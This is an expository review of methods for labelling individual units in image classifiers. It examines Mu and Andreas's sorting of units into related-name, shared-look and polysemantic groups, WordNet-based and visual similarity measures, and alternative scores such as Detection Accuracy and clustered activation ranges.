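| Concepts excluded | ceiling, floor | bench, pedestal, swivel chair |
| Summary | screens | flat areas |
| Verdict | related names and shared look | shared look only |

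Mu and Andreas define lexical coherence by the words in the formula. Five of the six concepts that unit 17's formula includes also appear in unit 3's, and the sixth, a courtroom, is another room where an audience sits facing the front. So if unit 3's words are related, unit 17's are too. The images may well show that unit 17 responds to blank walls and unit 3 to screens, which would justify the two summaries but wouldn't make one list of words less related than the other. The verdict seems to have followed the summary, since "screens" names a kind of thing and "flat areas" names a property.

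Unit 15 doesn't fit even this explanation. Its formula includes operating room, hospital room, cradle and dentist's office, three of which are medical rooms, and its summary, "beds", names a kind of thing. The formula and the summary both suggest the lexical class, but the unit is classed as "perceptual only".

A similar question arises for "domes" (unit 6) and "dome-like things" (unit 27). The formula for unit 6 contains gazebo, tent, dome, circus tent, hut, island, butte, mausoleum, greenhouse and bandstand. The formula for unit 27 contains cockpit, wave, viaduct, hovel, tent, dam, fountain, ice and dolmen. The first list has more buildings, so different verdicts are defensible. But it also includes island and butte (a steep, flat-topped hill), which are not buildings, and Mu and Andreas evidently accepted them.

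The definitions leave open how many unrelated concepts a group can contain before its names no longer count as related, or before the unit counts as polysemantic. Unit 33, "landscapes/horizons", includes a bulldozer among its badlands, deserts and canyons, and unit 0, "bars/surfaces", includes a button panel. Mu and Andreas still classed both as having related names. In unit 16, six of the ten concepts are indoor sports venues, but the formula also includes a windmill, a hangar, a fire escape and a subway corridor, and they classed the unit as polysemantic. In unit 38, five of the eight concepts are sports grounds or parts of them, and the others are a lighthouse, a water tower and a plane. They noticed that all of these could stand on grass, so they labelled the unit "perceptual only: things on grass".

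The same doubt applies to some of the units classed as polysemantic. Unit 4, "columns/chandeliers", includes courthouses, throne rooms, ballrooms, embassies, columns and chandeliers. These are all associated with grand public buildings, about as closely as a sink and a toilet are associated with bathrooms. Unit 9, "grass/balls/other", includes ball pits, playthings, kindergarten classrooms, day care centres, fruit and an artificial lake. Most of these relate to small children, and balls and fruit are round and brightly coloured. Elsewhere, the paper uses unit 321, "ball pit OR orchard OR bounce game", as an example of a group with a shared look.

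### How formula length affects the verdict

Longer formulas are more likely to contain an unrelated concept. If each concept independently had a 5% chance of being unrelated to the rest, 14% of three-concept formulas and 40% of ten-concept formulas would contain at least one unrelated concept. The share of polysemantic units therefore depends partly on the maximum formula length, which Mu and Andreas set at ten because the IoU improved little beyond that.

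In the appendix, the three-concept formulas for units 4, 9, 16 and 34, four of the thirteen polysemantic units, contain only names related by kind or by place. Unit 16's is "ice skating rink OR basketball court OR martial arts gym". Its added concepts are more than noise, because they raise the IoU from 0.064 to 0.112. Unit 34's added concepts raise it only from 0.032 to 0.034, and the unit's classification as polysemantic depends on one of them, the pantry.

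The paper's main figure of examples prints three-concept formulas for clarity, although the sorting used formulas with ten. It gives "skyscraper OR lighthouse OR water tower" (unit 192) as an example of related names and "bakery OR bank vault OR shopfront" (unit 439) as an example of polysemanticity, but leaves out the other concepts used to classify each unit. The figure also gives an IoU of 0.13 for unit 483, while an earlier worked example gives 0.16 for the same formula. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

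Even a formula of ten concepts captures only a small part of what a unit responds to. If the formula covers the same number of pixels as the unit's mask, an IoU of $s$ means that it covers a share $2s/(1+s)$ of the mask. At the mean IoU of 0.099, the concepts that a unit is sorted by therefore cover only 18% of its mask. Mu and Andreas acknowledge that considerable behaviour remains unexplained, and suggest noisy activations, errors by the unit and concepts missing from Broden as possible reasons.

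IoU also doesn't separate the verdicts very well. Among units 11 to 39, the mean IoU of the three-concept formulas is 0.092 for units with related names and a shared look, 0.067 for those with a shared look only and 0.070 for the polysemantic ones. Unit 31, "pool tables/others", is polysemantic but has an IoU of 0.124, higher than every "perceptual only" unit in this range. Its formula describes the unit comparatively well, so its mixture of pool tables, arcade machines and television cameras is harder to attribute to a poor fit than the mixture in unit 35.

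### The missing class

The sorting has no class for groups whose names are related in meaning but whose members look different, so the counts cover only three of the four combinations of meaning and appearance.

| | Members look alike | Members do not look alike |
|---|---|---|
| Names related | 50 units | no such class |
| Names not related | 28 units | 40 units (polysemantic) |

The ten specializations fall outside the table. The bottom right cell is also only approximate, since a polysemantic unit can have some related names.

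A unit that grouped concepts by meaning alone would have had to go into one of the existing classes, most likely the one with 50 units. A person who already knows that the names are related will usually find some resemblance in the images, especially when no rule specifies how close it has to be. Otherwise, the unit would probably have gone in with the polysemantic ones, perhaps with a summary that listed its parts. The count therefore can't be used to estimate how many units group concepts by meaning without appearance. The cell for such units is empty because of how Mu and Andreas defined their classes, so it would be a mistake to report it as a finding of zero.

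Unit 2 is a possible candidate. Its names mostly refer to bodies of water and wetlands, but its summary, "islands/grass/water", lists three things without identifying a shared look. They may share one, such as a flat expanse with a shoreline. The summaries of four other units in the same class, such as "windows/shelves" and "houses/decks", also list things instead of naming a common property.

To fill the gap, one group of people could have judged whether each unit's names were related without seeing any images, and another could have judged whether its masked regions looked alike without seeing any names. This would have measured how many units had related names but no shared look. It would also have kept one answer from influencing the other, as may have happened with units 3 and 17.

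### One sorting, with no measure of agreement

Mu and Andreas write only that they "manually inspected" the sample. They don't report how many people sorted each unit, whether anyone worked independently, or how they resolved disagreements. They used no numerical score of relatedness. The README for their code describes the programs for the two sets of experiments but gives no instructions for the sorting.

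The usual check is to have two people sort the same units separately and compare the results. Some agreement would occur by chance. If both assigned verdicts at random in the proportions of the 2020 count, they would still agree on about 30% of the units. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. If the two people agreed on 75% of the units, kappa would be 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Without such a figure, there is no way to put an error margin on the verdicts themselves.

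Of the 27 units in the appendix with a shared look, 15 (56%) also have related names. If units 15, 17 and 36 were counted as having related names too, as the words in their formulas would allow, the share would rise to 67%. If three units moved in the other direction, it would fall to 44%. Three disputed verdicts can therefore change the share by about as much as the sampling error on the main figure of 57%.

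None of the four published reviews of Mu and Andreas's paper asked about agreement between raters. One reviewer wanted experiments with end users and doubted that the work was reproducible, because the method builds its formulas heuristically. Another found the section on image classification interesting but too short for so complex a question. Mu and Andreas agreed that the choice of concepts and connectives strongly influences what the search finds, but replied that the work was reproducible because they had specified their inputs, concepts and models precisely and would release the code. That is a fair answer for the formulas, since anyone can run the search again, but the code doesn't reproduce a person's judgment that a list of words belongs together.

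According to the chair's summary of the reviews, Mu and Andreas promised to add caveats about labelled data to the final version. In the published paper, they warn that a property missing from the annotations cannot appear in a formula, and that its absence doesn't prove the network has failed to represent it. This matters most for the boundary between "perceptual only" and "polysemantic", since a person sorting units can easily miss a shared property that has no label. The true number of groups that share only a look may therefore be higher than 28.

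The sample also comes from only one layer of one ResNet-18, and Mu and Andreas left other layers to future work. The formulas describe only the top 0.5% of each unit's activations, and work from 2023 found that lower activations match different kinds of formulas. Even for the top activations, a unit's class can depend on the beam width used to search for its formula. The narrower beam's formula for unit 39 includes beds and pillows, and if Mu and Andreas had sorted that formula, they could easily have put the unit in the class with related names.

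## Scoring a group for meaning and for appearance

Two scores could replace the judgments that Mu and Andreas made by eye. One would measure how closely the names in a group are related, and the other how much the regions under the mask look alike. Researchers had built measures of both kinds well before 2020. The measures of meaning agree closely with one another but do badly on groups such as sink, toilet and bathtub, while the measures of appearance barely agree with one another.

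### A distance between meanings

Jiang and Conrath (1997), in *Semantic Similarity Based on Corpus Statistics and Lexical Taxonomy*, combined WordNet's hierarchy with word counts. Their measure starts from the information content of a concept $c$,

$$\mathrm{IC}(c) = -\log P(c),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability that a noun taken from a large body of text refers to $c$ or to anything below it in the hierarchy. General concepts cover many words, so they have a high probability and a low information content. The distance between two concepts is then

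$$d(c_1, c_2) = \mathrm{IC}(c_1) + \mathrm{IC}(c_2) - 2\,\mathrm{IC}(m),$$

where $m$ is the most specific hypernym that the two share. The formula adds up two climbs, one from $c_1$ to $m$ and one from $c_2$ to $m$, and the length of each climb is the information content lost on the way.

In the version of WordNet that Jiang and Conrath used, the most specific category containing both a car and a bicycle is "vehicle", which has an information content of 8.30. For a car and a fork, it is "artefact", with 3.53. If the information content of the two names stays fixed, changing their most specific shared category from "vehicle" to "artefact" adds 2 × (8.30 − 3.53), or about 9.5, to the distance.

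They tested the measure on 30 pairs of nouns that people had rated for similarity. This simple form correlates with the ratings at 0.81, and a version with extra weights for depth and density reaches 0.83. Counting the steps between two words gives only 0.60. Ratings from a second group of people correlated with the first group's at 0.88, so there is little room for improvement on this test. But the test includes easy pairs such as rooster and voyage. Most names in the formulas refer to man-made things or places, and the measure probably does worse within such a narrow range.

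A group of three names has three pairs, so its score would be the average of three distances. That average means little by itself, and the simplest comparison is with the averages for thousands of random groups of the same size, drawn from the concept inventory.

### Three groups in WordNet

The table shows where the members of three groups meet in WordNet 3.0.

| Group | Closest pair | They meet at | The other two pairs meet at |
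|---|---|---|---|
| sink, toilet, bathtub | sink and toilet | plumbing fixture | artefact |
| bed, pillow, cradle | bed and cradle | furniture | artefact |
| cradle, autobus, fire escape | cradle and autobus | instrumentality (an artefact that serves some end) | artefact |

In each group, two of the three pairs share no category more specific than "artefact". WordNet classes a bathtub as a vessel, along with other containers, and not as a plumbing fixture. It classes a pillow as a kind of cushion, which is a kind of padding, and a fire escape as a kind of stairway. For two of the three pairs, the bathroom fixtures are therefore no closer in the hierarchy than a cradle, a bus and a fire escape.

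Some invented numbers show how this affects the scores. Suppose that every name has an information content of 12, and that plumbing fixture has 10, furniture 8, instrumentality 4 and artefact 3.5. Each pair that meets at artefact is then 17 apart. The closest pairs in the three groups meet at the other three categories and are 4, 8 and 16 apart, so the group averages are 12.7, 14.0 and 16.7. Most people would expect this order, but it depends entirely on the closest pair in each group.

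It is also fragile. If "bathtub" were rarer than the other words and had an information content of 15, the bathroom group's average would rise to 14.7, and the fixtures would score as less related than the bedding. The values for rare words are also uncertain, because Jiang and Conrath took their counts from 100 passages of text that contain only about a quarter of WordNet's noun senses, and had to estimate the rest by smoothing.

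Jiang and Conrath noticed the same kind of failure in their own test. People rated "furnace" and "stove" as similar (3.11, compared with 3.92 for "car" and "automobile"), but the closest category the two words share in the hierarchy is "artefact". Their similarity under the measure was therefore 17.8, hardly more than the 17.5 for "chord" and "smile", which people rated at 0.13. Jiang and Conrath blamed the hierarchy, and suggested that a furnace belongs under devices or appliances.

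*Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) distinguishes semantic similarity, which uses only the "is a kind of" hierarchy, from semantic relatedness, which allows any link between meanings. A shared room or use counts only towards relatedness. This is a more basic problem for the bathroom group than the bathtub's misplacement in the hierarchy, because correcting the hierarchy could make the bathtub fit the group but not the pillow.

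The annotated images could supply a second score of meaning, based on how often two concepts appear in the same photograph compared with chance. Sinks and toilets would score high, as would beds and pillows, while a cradle and a bus would score close to zero. Using both scores would separate being the same kind of thing from being found in the same place, which Mu and Andreas's definition of lexical coherence combines. The second score also has a drawback, because things that often appear side by side tend to fall under the same coarse mask.

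A program that looks up names must also choose the right sense of each word. The first sense of "toilet" in WordNet, for example, is a room. Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, matched the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small images, to WordNet and got an unintended sense for 21 of them, including "tiger" as a fierce person. These errors affected 42 of the study's 100 pairs. The study's conclusion held after they were corrected, but a single wrong sense matters much more in a group of only three names.

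### Masks for broader categories

The distance between names measures how closely related the concepts in a group are, but not how broad a category the unit responds to, because Broden mostly has labels for specific things. If a unit responded to shelters in general, the search could only return a list of huts, tents and sheds.

Massidda and Bacciu (2022), in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, built the missing masks for broader categories. They matched each of Broden's object labels to a WordNet concept, then combined the masks of everything below a broader category to make its mask, so all pixels marked "dog" or "cat" also count as "animal". This turned 672 labels into 1,177 concepts that a program can compare with a unit directly.

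In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, the built concepts made up more than half of the concepts that passed the IoU threshold, even when the threshold was low, though they are only 43% of the inventory. Part of this may be double counting. In Massidda and Bacciu's example, the cat is the only annotated feline, so "feline" and "cat" have the same pixels and the same score. A match with a hypernym is evidence of a broad category only if the unit responds to more than one of the hypernym's annotated members.

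They scored each concept in two ways. One was the IoU. The other was recall, the share of the concept's pixels that fall inside the mask:

$$\mathrm{recall} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|C|}.$$

Massidda and Bacciu recommend recall for polysemantic units because it doesn't penalise a unit for also responding to other things. Their worked example is unit 196 in the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes.

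| Top five by IoU | IoU | Top five by recall | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| house | 0.098 | bandstand | 0.631 |
| shelter | 0.035 | pavilion | 0.568 |
| building | 0.031 | shed | 0.469 |
| roof | 0.025 | greenhouse | 0.403 |
| hovel | 0.021 | circus tent | 0.401 |

The two lists share no concepts. The first seems to describe a unit for houses, or perhaps buildings, and the second a unit for small structures in parks and gardens.

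Neither ranking can settle how broad the category is, because each has a bias about breadth built in. IoU works against concepts much larger than the mask. With $a$ and $c$ again standing for the shares of all pixels that the mask and the concept cover, and $s$ for the IoU, the share of the mask that lies on the concept is

$$\frac{s}{1+s}\left(1 + \frac{c}{a}\right).$$

The mask covers 0.5% of all pixels. If buildings covered 10%, which is a guess, an IoU of 0.031 would mean that 63% of the mask lies on buildings. So "building" could describe most of what the unit responds to despite its low IoU.

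Recall has the opposite bias. If the members' masks don't overlap, the recall of a hypernym is an average of its members' recalls, weighted by their size:

$$r_{\text{hypernym}} = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, r_i}{\sum_i c_i}.$$

A broad category's recall is an average over its members, so it can't be higher than the recall of its best member. Narrow categories would therefore top the recall list whatever the unit responded to.

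Comparing the members of one category with each other is more informative. A unit that responded to buildings in general would cover a similar share of every kind of building. Unit 196 covers 63% of bandstand pixels and 47% of shed pixels. For buildings as a whole, the IoU of 0.031 implies that it covers at most 6% of pixels, provided that buildings cover at least as many pixels as the unit's mask does. The unit's strongest responses therefore heavily favour certain structures over ordinary buildings. These structures don't form a branch of WordNet, since a shed is a building, a circus tent is a tent and a bandstand is a platform, but they all look like small free-standing structures with prominent roofs.

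This makes unit 196 a better candidate for "look only" than its top IoU label, "house", suggests. But bandstands are rare, so the 0.631 may come from a few photographs. Also, a mask limited to 0.5% of pixels can't cover much of a common category, so weaker activations might still spread over buildings of every kind.

Massidda and Bacciu also used the Jiang-Conrath measure, to link units in successive layers whose concepts are close in meaning. One of the clusters joins 27 units for clothing, which they later switched off to see which scenes the classifier then recognized less well. They required a similarity above 0.2 for the clothing cluster and above 0.7 for one about animals. A low threshold merges everything into a single cluster and a high one leaves few links, so someone still has to choose how similar two concepts must be to count as related.

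### Labels from a hierarchy of two million classes

A much larger hierarchy might contain the category that a unit responds to even when Broden and WordNet don't. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used about two million classes derived from Wikipedia's categories. Its method, concept induction, takes sets of positive and negative examples and searches for a class description that fits the positive examples and excludes the negative ones.

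They trained a network to distinguish ten kinds of scene, including bathrooms, kitchens, streets and skyscrapers, and studied a late layer of 64 units. Each unit in this layer outputs one number per image, not a spatial map. A unit's positive examples were the images that raised its activation to at least 80% of its maximum, and its negative examples were those that produced 20% of the maximum or less. The program was given a list of the annotated objects in each image, but not their locations. It returned the description with the highest coverage, which is the share of all examples that the description correctly classified as positive or negative.

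Every label had a coverage above 0.96. To check the labels, the researchers searched Google Images for each one, collected up to 200 new pictures and showed most of them to the network. Unit 1 was labelled "crosswalk", and 89% of 186 new crosswalk pictures activated it, compared with 29% of the pictures found with other labels. Other labels failed this check. "Dishcloth and toaster" had a coverage of 0.999, but only 16% of its new pictures activated the unit with that label, compared with 39% of pictures of other things. "Fire hydrant" had a coverage of 0.990, but only 6% of its new pictures activated its unit, compared with 13% of pictures of other things.

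With two million classes to choose from, a program can nearly always find some description that separates two modest sets of images. A good fit to the images used in the search therefore provides almost no evidence for the description, which has to be tested on new images. Mu and Andreas did not test their formulas this way.

Dalal and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its new pictures activated the unit, and 20 labels passed. For 19 of the 20, activations on held-out pictures were significantly higher for the unit's own label than for other labels. The exception was "building", with 81% against 73%.

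The confirmation rule may be weaker than they describe. They define activating a unit as reaching 80% of its maximum. For unit 1, that threshold is 8.72, and they report that 91% of the held-back crosswalk pictures reached it, so the average activation should be at least 7.9, but their table gives 4.17. The percentages make more sense as the share of pictures with any activation above zero. In every row of the table where fewer than half of the other pictures activate the unit, the median for those pictures is exactly zero. On that reading, a confirmed label means that the unit usually responds at least a little to the thing named.

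A unit that responds to the thing its label names can also respond to other things. Among the 20 confirmed labels, the share of other pictures that activate the unit ranges from 15%, for "open fireplace and coffee table", to 85%, for "central reservation" (the strip between the two sides of a motorway). Some pictures of central reservations, roads with cars, and fire hydrants activated the crosswalk unit. This unit may respond to street scenes in general, and "crosswalk" may just have been the best label available.

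The confirmed labels "shower stall and cistern", "lid and soap dispenser" and "flusher and soap dish" resemble the groups in the 2020 work. The objects in each label are found in the same room but are not of the same kind. Here the program joins names with "and", so such a label means only that the positive images tended to contain both objects. Since the network had learned to recognise bathrooms and the program had no location data, a unit that responded to any feature of a bathroom could have received these labels.

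Even with two million classes, the program mostly returned specific objects. Dalal and colleagues point out that lines, round shapes, contrast or colours might activate a unit, and that the hierarchy contains no such properties. The program therefore couldn't have returned them, and adding more kinds of object doesn't help to tell whether a unit responds to a kind of object or to its appearance.

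### Measuring appearance

The oldest measures of visual similarity compare simple statistics. Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, used three:

- A colour histogram counts how many pixels have each colour.
- A descriptor called GIST divides the image into a 4-by-4 grid and records how strong the edges are in each cell, for several directions and sizes. With three colour channels this gives 960 numbers.
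- A "bag of visual words" cuts out small patches around distinctive points, sorts them into 2,000 types and counts each type.

Brust and Denzler added measures that compare two images pixel by pixel. These measures are very sensitive to position, because shifting an image by one pixel changes its distance to other images and even to the original.

For a unit, the comparison should use only the regions under the mask, because backgrounds distort the result. Deselaers and Ferrari found this distortion when they compared whole photographs with objects cropped to the bounding boxes of their outlines. Dogs and horses often appear against similar scenery, so whole photographs of them look more alike than the animals do. For the same reason, a group such as sink, toilet and bathtub would score too high on visual similarity if whole photographs were used.

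Perceptual coherence needs only one shared property, so it makes more sense to score each property separately, and check whether the group is unusually uniform in any of them, than to use a single overall distance. For example, a cradle, a bus and a fire escape share vertical rails, which would have a good chance of showing up in a histogram of edge directions. Their colour histograms would have nothing in common, and an overall distance would average the one match with many mismatches. Checking many properties makes a chance match more likely, so the random comparison groups have to go through the same search.

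Human ratings are an alternative, since people notice properties that no statistic was designed to measure. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the largest set, 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects from the THINGS project. People saw three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. But a person who sees a sink, a toilet and a white bus may choose the bus because it doesn't belong in a bathroom. Vera warns that these ratings mix what people see with what they know. Brust and Denzler left out measures modelled on human judgment for the same reason.

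Vera's reanalysis of an older experiment shows how strong the mixture can be. Adults learned an invented word from three pictures and then chose the other pictures it applied to. They extended the word to 1.1% of the more distant members of the same broad category when the three pictures showed one narrow kind of thing, such as Dalmatians, and to 77.5% when the pictures showed three different animals. The test pictures were almost equally far from the examples in the two cases, with average distances of 0.892 and 0.845 by the embedding measure described below. The variety of the examples changed what people took the word to mean. Similarly, a person who reads a list of varied animals in a unit's formula could name the unit "animals" regardless of what the pictures have in common.

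### Features that already contain the category

The most popular modern measure is embedding distance. A trained network turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, and the distance between two images is one minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This measure captures shapes and textures that a colour histogram misses, and it is robust to changes in position and lighting.

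Using distances between the classifier's own features to decide whether a unit groups things by appearance would be circular. Training pushes the features of images with the same label together, whatever the images look like. Brust and Denzler warn that learned features can ignore differences that people plainly see, because training optimises the features to separate classes. Suppose a scene classifier has learned to place sinks near toilets only because both predict "bathroom". The distance between their features would be small, so the group would be scored as similar in appearance even though the closeness came from the shared room.

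The score is most circular when the embedding comes from the same layer as the unit. The mask selects regions that gave that unit high values, so the regions will be similar in at least one of the numbers being compared. Taking the embedding from a second network removes this problem, but not the influence of the labels if both networks learned from the same ones.

An untrained network is a useful control because it has learned no categories. Vera measured the distances between 3,400 pairs of categories in eight trained networks, an untrained network and raw pixels, and correlated each set with distances from the THINGS judgments. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.70 for seven of the trained networks and 0.29 for the eighth, which had learned to fill in hidden parts of images. It was 0.11 for the untrained network and 0.15 for raw pixels.

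The trained networks surely do measure appearance better to some extent, but human judgments also reflect knowledge of categories, so part of the agreement between the two may come from categories rather than appearance. The agreement alone can't show whether a network is better at measuring appearance or at sorting images into categories. Simple statistics and untrained features avoid this problem, but they miss much of what people see. If these crude measures find that a group looks alike, the result is convincing, but if they find no likeness, that proves little.

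### How far looks follow meaning

Things of the same kind don't always look alike, so a group needs separate scores for meaning and appearance. Several studies have measured how closely the two scores agree.

Deselaers and Ferrari used ImageNet, which then had about 9.4 million images in 14,791 categories taken from WordNet. For pairs of categories, they plotted visual distance against the Jiang-Conrath distance, which they calculated from each category's share of the images instead of word counts. Average visual distance rose steadily as the categories grew further apart in meaning. For cropped objects, the curve levelled off beyond a semantic distance of about 20, because categories that far apart look about equally different, as a dog does from a bus or a building.

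They present curves but no correlation coefficient. Each curve averages all the pairs at a similar semantic distance, which smooths the trend and hides the spread around it. A group of three concepts has only three pairs, and these may lie far from the trend.

Their categories also differ in how varied they look. More specific categories are more uniform, and natural ones such as "rift valley" are easy to represent with one typical image. Man-made things that people define by function, such as grates, were the hardest to represent this way. A unit that groups by meaning alone would be easiest to recognise in these functional categories, because no single look could explain its responses.

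Brust and Denzler measured how well semantic and visual similarity agree across the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. They computed five measures of each, averaged each set of five, and calculated the rank correlation between the two averages.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Semantic measures with one another | 0.89 |
| Visual measures with one another | 0.17 |
| Semantic average with visual average | 0.23 |
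| Visual average with "same class or not" | 0.17 |
| Semantic average with a network's confusions | 0.39 |
| Semantic average after shuffling the names, with the original | 0.01 |

The fourth row is a baseline that measures only whether two classes are identical. It correlates somewhat with visual similarity because images of one class resemble each other. The reported correlation with this baseline is 0.17 for both visual similarity and the semantic average. Controlling for the baseline with the usual partial correlation formula reduces the correlation between the semantic average and visual similarity from 0.23 to about 0.21, so most of it comes from relations between different classes.

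A correlation of 0.23 is low. If both similarities followed roughly normal distributions, about 42% of the pairs in the upper half for meaning would fall in the lower half for appearance. An orchid and a sunflower, for example, are both flowers but look quite different. Among pairs more similar in appearance than in meaning, the largest disagreements all involved the class "forest", paired with animals that people usually photograph among trees.

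The true link may be somewhat stronger, because the visual measures are so poor. If all five were noisy readings of a single underlying similarity, the standard correction for noise would raise 0.23 to about 0.33. That assumption is doubtful, because the five agree at only 0.17 and may measure different things. One of the five, how often trained networks confuse two classes, also biases the figure upward. Confusions follow meaning more closely than the overall average does, so part of the 0.23 probably comes from this measure, which is exposed to the circularity described above.

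In *A Visual Distance for WordNet*, Pérez-Arnal, Vilalta and colleagues (2018) define a distance between categories using the features of a trained network. For each category, they list the features whose values are typically unusually high. The similarity of two categories is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. They propose comparing this distance with distances in WordNet but leave that to future work. The comparison would have been hard to interpret because their network was trained on ImageNet, whose labels are WordNet categories.

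*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) compares classes without using images. It counts two classes as similar if the weights a network uses to compute their scores point in similar directions. It then keeps the strongest links between classes and measures how deep in WordNet each linked pair's closest shared hypernym lies. The paper reports that linked classes in well-known networks share quite specific hypernyms. When two linked classes share only a hypernym near the top of the hierarchy, it suggests, the link may come from a shared environment or a purely visual resemblance. The same check would work on the concepts in a unit's formula. A group whose closest shared hypernym is "artefact" would be a candidate for "look only" or for a shared room.

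Vera's study shows that grouping by appearance alone can look like grouping by meaning, at least as far as an embedding measures appearance. A simple program learned invented words that each covered two CIFAR-100 classes. It used only distances between image embeddings from a network trained without labels, and had no information about categories. It learned words for two classes from the same broad category more accurately than other words (91.5% against 84.5%), which would ordinarily suggest that the category helped. The advantage disappeared when Vera controlled for embedding distance. Only six of the 100 pairs combined classes from the same broad category, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Embedding distance clearly predicted accuracy across all 100 pairs, and adding WordNet distance did not improve the prediction.

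## Checking whether the group label holds up

A trained unit gives the same activations for the same photograph every time, but its label can change depending on the score, activation range, list of concepts and set of images chosen before the search. A different choice can turn a coherent group into a mixed one or reduce it to a single concept.

### Counting images instead of pixels

The 2020 search picks the formula with the highest IoU, and the higher IoU then serves as evidence that longer formulas describe units better. Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, objected to using one number for both purposes. They proposed a second measure, which counts images:

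$$\mathrm{DetAcc}(u, E) = \frac{\text{images in which the mask of } u \text{ overlaps } E}{\text{images that contain } E}.$$

Here $E$ is a concept or a formula. If 200 photographs contain a sink and the unit's mask touches the sink in 90 of them, the Detection Accuracy is 0.45. One shared pixel counts as touching, so the mask doesn't have to cover the sink well.

They compared each unit's best single concept with its best formula of up to three concepts, in four networks trained on Places365.

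| Network | Units | IoU higher for the formula | Detection Accuracy higher for the formula | Detection Accuracy higher for the single concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 60.9% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45.3% | 53.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 42.8% | 56.5% |

The formula has a higher IoU than the single concept for all but one of the ResNet-18 units, but a lower Detection Accuracy for more than half of them.

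Makinwa and colleagues regard the second measure as the more objective one, but it has a bias of its own. Suppose concepts $A$ and $B$ appear in $n_A$ and $n_B$ images, never in the same one, and have Detection Accuracies $d_A$ and $d_B$. Then

$$\mathrm{DetAcc}(A \text{ OR } B) = \frac{n_A d_A + n_B d_B}{n_A + n_B},$$

which lies between $d_A$ and $d_B$. A group of this kind can never score higher than its best member, even if the unit responds to every member.

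The result is different when the group's members appear in the same photographs. Suppose 100 bathroom photographs each contain a sink and a toilet, and the mask touches the sink in 60, the toilet in 60, and at least one of the two in 80. Each concept alone scores 0.60, but "sink OR toilet" scores 0.80. Detection Accuracy therefore favours groups of things from the same room over groups such as cradle, bus and fire escape, whose members rarely appear together, even if the unit responds equally well to the members of both.

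The main evidence for Detection Accuracy is that it correlates with the classifier's accuracy. For each unit, Makinwa and colleagues took the images in which the unit was active and its label was present, and recorded how often the network classified them correctly. Across units, this accuracy correlates with Detection Accuracy at 0.58 for single concepts and 0.49 for three-concept formulas, compared with 0.04 and 0.12 for IoU. The researchers conclude that Detection Accuracy better reflects how concepts contribute to correct predictions. Scene labels may account for some of the correlation, though. A photograph labelled "bullring" counts as a detection if the mask appears anywhere in it, and a scene that reliably activates a unit is probably also easy for the network to recognise.

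Makinwa and colleagues then changed the search so that it still ranked formulas by IoU but stopped adding concepts once Detection Accuracy no longer improved. Of the 512 ResNet-18 units, 245 kept a single concept. The researchers inspected these labels by hand and judged that in 179 of them (73%) the single concept already named the perceptual abstraction that the longer formula had expressed. Unit 32, whose best single concept is "red", would fit this description. The other 66 kept a single concept only because longer formulas did not raise Detection Accuracy.

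A unit with a one-concept label has no group to sort, so this rule would remove 48% of the layer from the 2020 classes. It would probably remove some doubtful polysemantic verdicts, such as the one that depends on the concept "pantry" in unit 34's formula. It could also remove real groups, such as the sports fields of unit 106, whose one-concept label is "bullring". Like the 2020 count, the figure of 179 comes from manual inspection with no measure of agreement. Makinwa and colleagues found the 2020 classes again among the units that kept longer formulas, but gave no counts.

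They also tried using Detection Accuracy to choose among the formulas with the highest IoU. This gave 438 units a single concept, and the correlation with the classifier's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.36. They concluded that the measure is better for evaluating labels than for generating them.

Two years later, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, used the name "Detection Accuracy" for a ratio of pixels, which Massidda and Bacciu call recall, and "sample coverage" for the ratio of images. In ResNet-18, whether single concepts or three-concept formulas score higher depends on which ratio is used. Single concepts average 0.58 by images and 0.15 by pixels, while the formulas average 0.53 and 0.18.

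### Looking below the top 0.5%

La Rosa and colleagues also examined the activations that the 2020 search ignored. They divided all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges with k-means, an algorithm that clusters nearby values. For each range, they made a mask of the pixels whose values fell inside it and searched for the best formula of up to three concepts, so every unit received five labels.

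In the lowest range, the labels were often unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", or mixtures of colours with something common such as sky. The same few labels appeared for many units. To check whether the units were responding weakly to colours, La Rosa and colleagues also ran the search on untrained networks, where all five ranges received labels of this kind. The search returns these labels when the activations have no pattern it can describe, and the researchers call ranges with such labels unspecialized.

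| Range | Unspecialized in ResNet-18 | Unspecialized in DenseNet-161 | Mean IoU in ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 5% | 0.27 |
| 2 | 37% | 60% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1% | 95% | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0% | 30% | 0.10 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 5% | 0.09 |

The percentages come from 128 randomly chosen units. In both networks, the unspecialized ranges are mostly those near zero. The values nearest zero are in the lowest range in the ResNet-18 layer, where a function called ReLU sets all negative values to zero, and in the middle range in the DenseNet layer, which has no ReLU and can give negative values.

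In the last column, the range with the least informative labels has the highest IoU scores, so a high IoU does not mean that a label is informative. A mask for low activations covers much of each image, and so do common colours, so the two overlap heavily whatever the unit does.

Mask size could also explain why colours become more common in the labels when the range is wider. La Rosa and colleagues rejected this as a full explanation, partly because high and low ranges of equal size gave different mixtures of labels. This is reasonable evidence that activation level matters as well as mask size.

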